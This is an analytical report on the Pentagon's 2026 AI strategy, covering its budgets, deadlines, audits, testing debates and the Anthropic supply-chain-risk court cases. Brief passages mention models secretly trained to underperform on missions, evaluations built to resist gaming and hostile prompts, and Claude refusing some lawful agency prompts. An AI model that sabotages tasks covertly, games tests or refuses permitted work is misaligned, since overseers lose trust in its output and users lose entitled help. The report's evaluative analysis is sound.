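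A defender of Project Grant can answer that static forces frighten opponents too, and that watching the opponent's response closely is the best protection against this mistake. If the opponent starts moving its missiles out of their bases after a bomber flight, the staff can cancel the next flight. They can reduce dynamic pressure within a day, but they can hardly do that with a base that took ten years to build. The opponent also needs to know what would end the pressure, because otherwise it has no reason to hold back.

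That answer depends on analysts being able to tell fear from aggression, which may be hard because a frightened government and one planning an attack may both move their missiles out of their bases. Software could detect the movement within minutes without identifying the reason for it. Intercepted conversations might reveal the reason, as might a telephone call between the two governments, which would not require AI.

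### What official silence can show

The department has good reasons to keep most of this secret. Results from Open Arsenal would reveal which enemy systems the US understands, and results from Project Grant would reveal which of an opponent's reactions American analysts watch. The two projects might therefore look much the same from outside whether they succeeded or were abandoned, so the lack of published results is very weak evidence of failure and no evidence of hidden success.

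Secrecy is a better explanation for the lack of published results than for the lack of basic facts about the two projects. Hegseth named both in a public memo and put other initiatives in a classified annex, so the existence of these two is not secret. The department has also named the commands and companies behind Agent Network, which works mainly with classified data. It could presumably identify Open Arsenal's sponsoring organisation without revealing anything about enemy weapons. The absence of leaders' names is less significant, because the department has not published a list of leaders for the other five projects either.

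Congress may know more than the public, since Stanley offered in May to brief the subcommittee's members on each project "in greater detail". A closed briefing could show whether anyone outside the CDAO has used either project's product.

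## Money, staff and deadlines

None of the seven projects has its own line in the Pentagon's list of defence-wide research programmes for fiscal year 2027, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (Department of War, 2026), published in April with the president's budget request. The projects may still be funded, because one line can cover many efforts and the department buys much of its software from operating accounts. But outsiders can't tell from the list what Swarm Forge or Project Grant costs.

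"Funding" can refer to money at several stages. The president requests it, Congress appropriates it, and the department obligates it by signing a contract, then pays the contractor as the work proceeds. Even the "actuals" in the April list are sums the department was entitled to commit, which may differ from what it has paid out.

### The fiscal 2026 money

The One Big Beautiful Bill is the best documented of the three funding sources Hegseth named in the memo. The act gave the department about $151 billion, usable until September 2029. Defense One, which obtained the spending plan in February, reports that the act requires the Pentagon to spend the money, unlike most annual defence funding. Large parts of the plan are classified. The biggest group of allocations, $24.4 billion, is for missile defence.

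The two sums labelled as AI make up less than 1% of the $151 billion. ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists $1.219 billion for purposes such as AI for attack systems, a digital test environment and Cyber Command's AI work. Another entry, ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20006* (2025), lists $200 million for using automation and AI to speed up audits of the department's accounts. Congress passed the act in July 2025, six months before Hegseth announced the projects, so it can't have set this money aside for them by name.

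The April list shows where the department planned to spend some of the act's money in fiscal 2026. It planned to put $275 million into joint command and control, $250 million into a line called Alpha-1 and $5 million into a line named after the CDAO. Congress had already appropriated the money, but the list does not show how much of it the department has since put into contracts.

According to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026), the department wanted to allocate as much of the money as possible by 30 September 2026, three years before it had to, partly because a future Democratic Congress might try to take back money not yet under contract. Because officials had this political reason to sign, a signed contract is weaker evidence than usual that a project is ready.

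The Joint Acceleration Reserve is presumably money that senior officials hold back from programmes and hand out later. Its size does not seem to be public. GovWin IQ's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026) reports that Hegseth, in his January speech, also ordered the services to set aside an "innovation insertion increment" in their programme budgets. That could help a service adopt something a pace-setting project has produced, but Hegseth gave no percentage in the quoted passage.

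### The fiscal 2027 request

The research budget lines that seem closest to the projects have changed a great deal in two years. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and those for 2026 include money from the One Big Beautiful Bill.

| Research line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines in the CDAO's name | 349.5 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities | None | 387.2 | 481.8 |
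| Alpha-1 Development Activities | 48.5 | 645.9 | 1,469.8 |
| JADC2 Development and Experimentation | 413.2 | 568.6 | 2,109.9 |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | None | 225.9 | 54,599.7 |

The research money listed under the CDAO has fallen by 97%, probably because the department moved most of it elsewhere. The Enterprise Platforms line appeared in the same year that the CDAO's own lines shrank. The list does not show which office runs Enterprise Platforms, Alpha-1 or JADC2. If the CDAO ran all three, its research money would rise from about $0.8 billion in 2025 to $4.1 billion in 2027.

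Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the department's effort to connect the services' sensors, commanders and weapons. MeriTalk lists the Maven Smart System among the systems serving this effort, so the JADC2 budget line may include part of the $1.5 billion request for Maven. Agent Network also builds on Palantir's software and could benefit, but this is a guess based on the names.

The last line, for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, is by far the largest. The group works on uncrewed weapons and would receive about 240 times as much as in 2026. If the department buys swarms in large numbers, the money is more likely to come from this group than from the CDAO.

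Almost all of that increase depends on a bill that Congress may not pass. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* puts the whole defence request at $1.5 trillion, of which $350 billion would come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The budget documents call this money "mandatory", as opposed to the "discretionary" money in the annual bills. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI and drones among the department's priorities for the mandatory money.

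A failed reconciliation bill would hurt drone purchases and data centres much more than the work closest to the seven projects, although those projects need computing power too. Mandatory money makes up $53.6 billion of the Autonomous Warfare Group's $54.6 billion. The plan for a "sovereign AI arsenal", which MeriTalk puts at $46 billion over several years, is probably also at risk. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found that a related purchase of AI infrastructure relied entirely on mandatory money and had received nothing in earlier years. The JADC2 and Enterprise Platforms requests are entirely discretionary, and Alpha-1's is about two-thirds discretionary.

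The bill's prospects looked poor by July, when Lackey (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that top Republican appropriators had "poured cold water" on it. Lackey was more worried about the operating accounts, from which military headquarters buy most of their software. The war with Iran had depleted them, and a command that wanted an AI planning tool had to fund it from the same account as flying hours and maintenance. In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for defence, but no dedicated sum for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy".

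Lackey acknowledges that his company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to combatant commands, so he has an interest in such a fund. The request also included $17.3 billion for operational costs, which could relieve the same accounts, although that item does not mention software. Still, his point about competing needs is convincing. It applies especially to GenAI.mil and Agent Network, because licences and computing power must be paid for every year.

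### The memo's deadlines and their outcomes

All the orders in this table come from the Department of War memo except the one due on 11 February, which Hegseth gave in his speech of 12 January, as Lopez reported. "None found" means that there is no known public report of the outcome. Many of these orders produce internal papers that the department would not normally publish, so the lack of a report does not mean that officials missed the deadline.

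| Date in 2026 | What was due | Publicly known outcome | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February (30 days) | At least three fast-follow projects from each military department, command and agency | "Already underway" in May, with no list or number | Stanley |
| 8 February | Current data catalogues sent to the CDAO | None found | None |
| 8 February | Ways for AI developers to use intelligence data | None found | None |
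| 8 February | An AI Integration Lead for each service chief and combatant commander | None found | None |
| 11 February | Measures of deployment speed for the seven projects | None found | None |
| 10 March (60 days) | Plans for hiring and developing AI staff | None found | None |
| 9 April | Decisions on those plans, if they arrived on the last day | None found | None |
| 9 April (90 days) | Benchmarks for model objectivity | None found | None |
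| 8 July (180 days) | "Any lawful use" terms in contracts for AI services | None found for contracts as a whole | None |
| 9 July (six months) | First demonstrations by transition-partner users | Missed by the department, though Swarm Forge's June event may have qualified | Kane and Chaudhry; Jamison |
| 30 September (end of fiscal 2026) | A start on enabling the seven projects | All seven "launched" by May | Stanley |
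| Every month | Progress shown to Feinberg and Michael; a meeting of the Barrier Removal Board | None found | None |
| Every quarter | A Joint Staff report to Hegseth on the services' AI concepts | None found | None |

Most of what is known about outcomes comes from Stanley, whose office was responsible for much of the work. The one clear judgement of failure comes from critics of the strategy. Neither is ideal evidence. The department could provide better evidence without revealing secrets by publishing how many commands had appointed an AI lead or delivered a data catalogue.

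Meeting every deadline would mainly show how much effort and priority the department gave the projects. If Indo-Pacific Command appointed its AI lead by 8 February, its commander took the order seriously, but the appointment would not show whether the command can now find a missile launcher faster or with fewer mistakes. Similarly, a big budget shows what the department considers important before anyone knows whether the product works.

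### Leaders and recruits

Stanley was appointed three days after Hegseth signed the memo and the six-month period began. Mapes was still acting principal deputy when Federal News Network interviewed him in May. By September the CDAO website listed him as principal deputy.

Turnover has been quicker at Maven. DefenseScoop reported Army Colonel Molly Solsbury's appointment as director on 5 August, and Vincent reported her departure less than four months later, in November. The change came while the department was turning Maven into a permanent programme, when it most needed someone who knew the contracts.

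At the end of June the department and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, began War Force, a drive to recruit software engineers. In OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, Michael linked the drive directly to the AI strategy. A defence official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire 'hundreds' of software engineers for 2-year tours* that the CDAO was using it "extensively" and that some recruits would work inside individual military units. Engineers in the early Project Maven similarly sat with the analysts who needed their software.

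The official spoke of hiring hundreds of people for the department, on top of at least 1,000 for the government-wide Tech Force, but OPM described a campaign to attract "hundreds of highly qualified applicants", which could produce far fewer hires. The number hired does not seem to be public.

Applications closed on 10 July, the day after the first demonstrations were due, so the hiring drive came too late to help with them. Recruits must be eligible for a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and a new engineer who is still waiting for one can't work on the classified networks that Agent Network needs.

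Salaries are probably not the main obstacle. Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000 a year, and if War Force pays the same, 300 engineers would cost $45 million to $60 million a year, far less than the annual request for Alpha-1. Keeping the engineers may be harder than paying them. *Pentagon Campaign Seeks Engineers for Defense AI and Software Modernization* notes that the appointments last up to two years and can be extended to four, and raises the question of who will maintain the software after the engineers leave.

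The department is recruiting engineers, but it has fewer independent testers than before. Hegseth's 2025 order cut the operational test office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, although staffing later recovered in part, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The April budget requests $112 million for operational testing, down from $336 million, but would more than double a separate line for testing technology, to $3.8 billion.

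### What the auditors found

The most relevant audit is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It covers "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, rather than progress on the seven projects. But the CDAO is in charge of both, and the auditors examined whether it had the people and procedures for one of its central duties.

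As of February 2026, the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO puts the number of reported AI uses across the department that month at 378, or 126 for each of those three people. This ratio overstates their workload because the services and agencies do most of the detailed work themselves, but it suggests that the central office could give few of the uses much individual attention.

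That makes coordination more important, but a council meant to bring the department's Responsible AI staff together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the audit. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that collaboration would have helped solve problems they ran into during the gap. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter.

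That gap ended months before Hegseth signed the memo, so the memo did not cause it. The staffing figure dates from only a month after the signing, which is too soon to blame the memo with any confidence. The CDAO's organisational problems are older still. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) found that delays in the office's governance documents had left its roles unclear. Hegseth gave many new deadlines to an office that was already struggling with its existing duties.

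GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their system's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output. Ten selected cases can't show how common these gaps are among the 378.

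The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to define the council's roles and meeting schedule and to address the staffing needs, but it may not act on them quickly. In December 2023 GAO recommended that the department make someone responsible for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed, but the recommendation was still open in August 2026, five months after every component's plan for hiring AI staff was due. In its October report, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

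## The dispute over speed, testing and limits on use

GAO's auditors wanted the department to fix the gaps in its AI oversight, but Hegseth considers slowness the bigger problem. He wrote in the Department of War memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. A poorly aligned model may ignore an instruction or take a shortcut that its users would have forbidden. Hegseth did not define the term, and he probably meant more broadly that troops should get useful tools before engineers have removed every fault.

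The sentence compares two risks without estimating either, and which is greater depends on the tool. Suppose a tool would save a headquarters 1,000 hours of work a month, and three months of testing would have a 10% chance of revealing a serious fault. Skipping the tests saves 3,000 hours, which is worthwhile if the fault would take less than 30,000 hours to fix. That is probably true of software that drafts letters. But if the software might label a school as a barracks, the harm can't be measured in staff hours. Hegseth did not distinguish between the two kinds of tool.

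### The case for speed

"Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said when the strategy came out, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the National Defense University, report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael believes the department has long used too little AI.

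Some former officials agree with him about the problem. Five months before the memo, Radha Iyengar Plumb, a former head of the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence, published *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) with the Council on Foreign Relations. The article describes a Pentagon full of impressive pilot projects that never spread. Its best example of a better method is the effort to connect the services' sensors and commanders. Military users worked directly with engineers, who produced a first usable version in 18 months and deployed it worldwide six months later. Plumb's old office led that work, so she is partly praising her own record, but the example supports Hegseth's belief that people learn faster from using a tool than from planning it.

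They don't fully support him, though. They wrote the article to criticise the decision to put the CDAO under Michael, because they expected it to slow adoption by exposing the office to the ordinary budget process. They also called the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy", and Hegseth's sentence about alignment presents such a choice. In their view, the Pentagon's existing guardrails, such as human oversight, are a reason to adopt AI with confidence.

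Hegseth wants to measure success through "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from users in days. This works well for faults that users can see, such as software labeling tractors as tanks, which an analyst will quickly report. But analysts can't report a tank that the software missed if they don't know it was there. Field feedback is also slow to reveal rare errors, which may be the most serious.

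#### The comparison with China

The Foreign Policy Research Institute makes the fullest strategic argument for speed. It sees the rivalry with China as a contest over adoption, or how quickly a promising tool moves from experiment to trusted use across a whole force. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties universities, laboratories and commercial companies to military needs, so software from a private firm can reach the armed forces through many channels.

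The evidence comes from a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence institutes were the core suppliers, but many newer firms also won contracts. The institute found no single Chinese counterpart to the seven projects. China relies on state-directed projects, competitions and procurement, whereas Hegseth has to spread new tools through a department whose parts often act independently.

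Contract awards show that the Chinese military is buying AI from a wide range of suppliers, but not how long a product takes to reach a unit or whether it works there. The study therefore supports the claim that China is adopting military AI, but not that it is doing so faster than the United States. Fielding unreliable software quickly may also weaken a rival.

The institute proposes "safe speed", in which every waiver from the Barrier Removal Board would come with continuous evaluation and records that auditors can check. It also wants the department to track "rollback time", the time a unit needs to restore an earlier version of its software. This measure is useful because a mistake does much less harm if a unit can undo it within minutes. The institute also warns that the 30-day rule for new models could make the military dependent on a few large developers.

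### The case for more testing

In the Brennan Center report *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) accept that AI can help the military, but object that the department is adopting it faster while cutting back its weapons testing and its work on preventing civilian harm. They write that many claims about military AI's effectiveness remain untested.

They cite two failures. Drones from American start-ups made many errors in Ukraine, were hard to repair and failed under fairly basic jamming. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that combine augmented reality with AI, but got no effective prototype and passed the contract to Anduril. Neither case is clear evidence against speed. Ukraine had not relied heavily on the drones and could stop using them, which is how fast experimentation is supposed to work. The headset project began in 2018, and its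 failure took years. The examples better support Toh and Ayoub's narrower warning about putting unproven tools into core combat functions, where a commander cannot simply switch to something else.

They also point to Gaza, where inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants contributed to Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. Human approval did not prevent those deaths. Congress and the public often lack basic information about how well such systems perform. The Pentagon may also lack the data to monitor the software, because companies own it.

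In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung criticise Hegseth for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. Both work at the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained foreign policy. Their criticism is somewhat unfair, since Hegseth also ordered metrics for mission impact. But he called cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables" and did not ask for any measure of reliability.

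They place the strategy in a long line of supposed technological miracles, from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam to precision bombing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Government auditors found that the air campaign had used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed. This history shows how far an official account of a new weapon can differ from independent measurement, which fewer people are now available to do. It does not prove that the military adopted the bombs too fast.

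#### What the strategy omits about ethics

The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Defense One noted that Hegseth's strategy memo does not mention the ethical use of AI. Its section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" bans models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers. Hegseth did not repeal the principles, but he ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, which could change the principles without much public notice.

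Defense One expects confusion because the department's older preference for human control over autonomous weapons remains alongside a clause permitting any lawful use. Commanders could interpret the two together in different ways. Abou-Elias and Hartung add that the memo gives no detailed guidance on the laws of war.

The department can reply that those laws apply whether or not a strategy repeats them, and that the clause includes the word "lawful". Both points are correct, but the laws of war, which require commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, set no maximum error rate for software. Somebody still has to decide how accurate a target-recognition model must be before a unit relies on it, and testing standards and ethical principles are meant to guide that decision.

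#### The department's promises of testing

The department has promised testing and human oversight, most explicitly when it launched Agent Network. The best evidence that it does test AI comes from its court case with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records undisputed evidence that the department and its cloud providers examined every new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Evaluators gave each model prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests.

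This is more convincing than a press release, since both sides had lawyers looking for mistakes, but it concerns one company's models. A model that passes testing may still perform badly in a larger system that relies on other software, old data and rushed officers.

### What Congress requires

The department's push for speed must also comply with the law. President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth signed the memo. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, compares the act with the memo. Courtney is a Navy lieutenant writing in a personal capacity.

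| Section of the act | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| 1512 | Write a department-wide policy on the security and governance of AI within 180 days, by 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Create a security framework for AI that extends existing cybersecurity rules, including those for contractors |
| 1515 | Add AI to compulsory cybersecurity training |
| 1533 | Set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models and develop standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use |
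| 1534 | Provide "sandboxes", isolated environments where staff can try out AI |
| 1535 | Establish a steering committee on the future of AI |

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive any of these duties, because Congress imposed them. Section 1533 is the most important for this dispute. It requires principles for the ethical use of AI, which Hegseth's memo does not address. It also provides for standardising testing, though Hegseth listed testing among the areas where he wanted to remove "blockers".

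As Courtney describes them, none of these provisions forbids the department from deploying a model within 30 days, and sandboxes should make experiments easier. A conflict would arise if the assessment team required a two-month test, but the department could avoid this by designing shorter tests.

The more immediate obstacle is the approval process. Courtney finds that all three services he studied routinely need three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. The Army may need separate approvals for an office network and for equipment in the field. He thinks the board can't solve this, because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they appear.

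Much of the delay comes from repeated work. Suppose the Air Force has certified an AI tool that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers don't have to read the Air Force's evidence. Each service also has its own view of how many tests are enough and which statistical methods are acceptable. Courtney proposes common standards of evidence that become stricter as the risk increases. The Navy would still have to test the tool on turbines, but it could skip whatever the Air Force had already established. This proposal is the most promising answer to the dispute, because removing duplicated tests saves time without reducing safety.

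### MYSTIC DEPOT

The department has also looked for a faster way to test AI systems. The DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT, with responses due by 24 March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*. An evaluation harness is software that gives any AI system the same tasks, scores the results and produces a report. Officials want to use it across many programmes and on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work.

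The government would set its own benchmarks, including the tasks and scoring rules. The solicitation calls for "gaming resistance", presumably so that a company can't get a high score by training its model on the questions. The harness would also simulate failing networks and attack the model with hostile prompts. In some tests, experts would compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. This comparison would be especially valuable for Agent Network, where the quality of a decision depends on both the agents and the commander.

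Automation would help most in testing for rare errors. If a model makes no serious error in 300 independent tests, evaluators can be 95% confident only that its rate of serious errors is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a serious error. People would need months to write and grade that many tests, but software might do it overnight.

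These figures hold only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. It is also much easier to score an answer about fuel supplies, which is either right or wrong, than a recommendation to wait a day before attacking. MYSTIC DEPOT could therefore reconcile speed and testing for many office and logistics tools, but it would help less with the decisions that worry critics most. The request also weakens the claim that the department has lost interest in testing, although the department could ask for a tool without ever using it to stop a bad product.

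### "Any lawful use"

AI companies usually attach usage policies to their models, contract terms that forbid certain uses. Hegseth wants the military to use models free of any such terms that "may limit lawful military applications", so he ordered "any lawful use" language for every AI contract. Only the law and any rules the department sets for itself would then limit what it does with a model.

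A company could accept the contract clause and still supply a model that refuses lawful tasks, because the clause doesn't change what the model can do or has learned to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. The department would therefore have to test for refusals separately.

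The argument for the clause is that elected leaders answer for the use of force, while a company's managers answer to its owners, and that an officer under attack can't stop to interpret a supplier's terms of service. The argument against it is that the law has not caught up with the technology. For example, Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers. A human analyst can follow a few people through such data, but an AI system might profile millions. Toh and Ayoub think large-scale analysis of Americans' sensitive data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Until a court or Congress settles the question, the department would decide for itself what counts as lawful.

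### The conflict with Anthropic

Anthropic was already a major supplier when the dispute began. It had one of the CDAO's 2025 agreements and, after 18 months of vetting, a clearance for Top Secret work. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

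Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The immediate disagreement was therefore mostly about who should decide, and about what the department might want to do later.

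Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account the department did not dispute. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

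The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

#### Is Anthropic a supply chain risk?

Congress created this kind of power mainly to keep saboteurs and spies out of military computer systems. In a four-page memorandum on 2 March, Michael gave the department's reasons for using it. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions, and had become increasingly hostile in the press.

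The first reason failed in the California litigation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model it has delivered. The department conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. There was more evidence for the approval role. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to consider exceptions to a restriction if the department called them in real time. An officer facing incoming missiles would not want to make that call, but an offer to relax two restrictions is much less than a general veto over operations.

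The remaining issue is whether the department can trust its suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a technology the military depends on. The concern is reasonable for future models, because a company that disapproves of a mission could train the next version to perform worse at it, and testers might not notice. But the department could refuse to install a new model until it had tested it. The department also has not produced evidence that Anthropic planned to degrade a model in this way.

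The department's own behaviour also made the danger look smaller. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Officials could answer that hard bargaining is normal and that a country sometimes needs a supplier it does not fully trust. But they gave the California court no evidence explaining why they later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive cybersecurity work.

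#### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
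| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | Claim rejected |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had a right to respond first | Claim rejected |
| Was there a risk as the law defines it? | No | Yes |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to bar military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Neither side disputed that the department remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

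The appeals court was more deferential to the government from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed a fairly contained financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchases during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

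In September, Katsas and Rao held for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in the continued use of Claude (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Hegseth welcomed the decision, and a department spokesman said it completely validated the department's position.

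The judges' worry about unpredictable models fits poorly with Hegseth's strategy. He told his staff to accept the risks of imperfect alignment, but his lawyers successfully defended a ban on a model that judges considered too unpredictable. All large models are unpredictable, including those that replaced Claude, though the department can say that it objects to the supplier's intentions and not to ordinary faults. Unpredictability was also Anthropic's own reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

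On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

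The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. Contractors have more freedom than Hegseth's announcement suggested. According to the legal update *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers in the California case said the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

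### Where the sides part

Hardly anyone in this dispute defends slow paperwork, and even the Foreign Policy Research Institute, which supports the strategy, wants continuous evaluation. The sides disagree about how much safety the department loses when it removes a particular check. Officials could help answer that by using the department's own files to count, for each kind of software, how many months approval took and how often it revealed a serious fault. Hegseth would be right about office tools if reviewers found a serious fault in one of every 200 cases, but wrong about targeting software if they found one in every five.

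Another disagreement is over whether feedback from troops can replace independent tests before a tool enters service. The department could test this by running a MYSTIC DEPOT harness on tools that units have used for a year and counting the serious faults that no user had reported. Finding few such faults would support Hegseth's faith in field experiments, while finding many would be a strong reason to rebuild the test office.

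To compare the United States with China, it would help to know how long each takes to get a system from a signed contract to regular use by an ordinary unit, measured the same way in both countries. Intelligence agencies may have some of this information about China, but the department has not published it even for its own seven projects. The comparison would settle only part of the argument, because a Chinese lead would be a reason to hurry but would not show which tests to drop.

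Evidence is least useful for settling who may set limits beyond the law. Better test results could change Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons, which is based on what today's models can do reliably, but would not remove its objection to mass surveillance, which becomes more serious as the models improve. Congress could settle the surveillance question by deciding what the military may do with Americans' data. The courts probably won't settle it, because even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, the department can keep buying from companies that accept "any lawful use".
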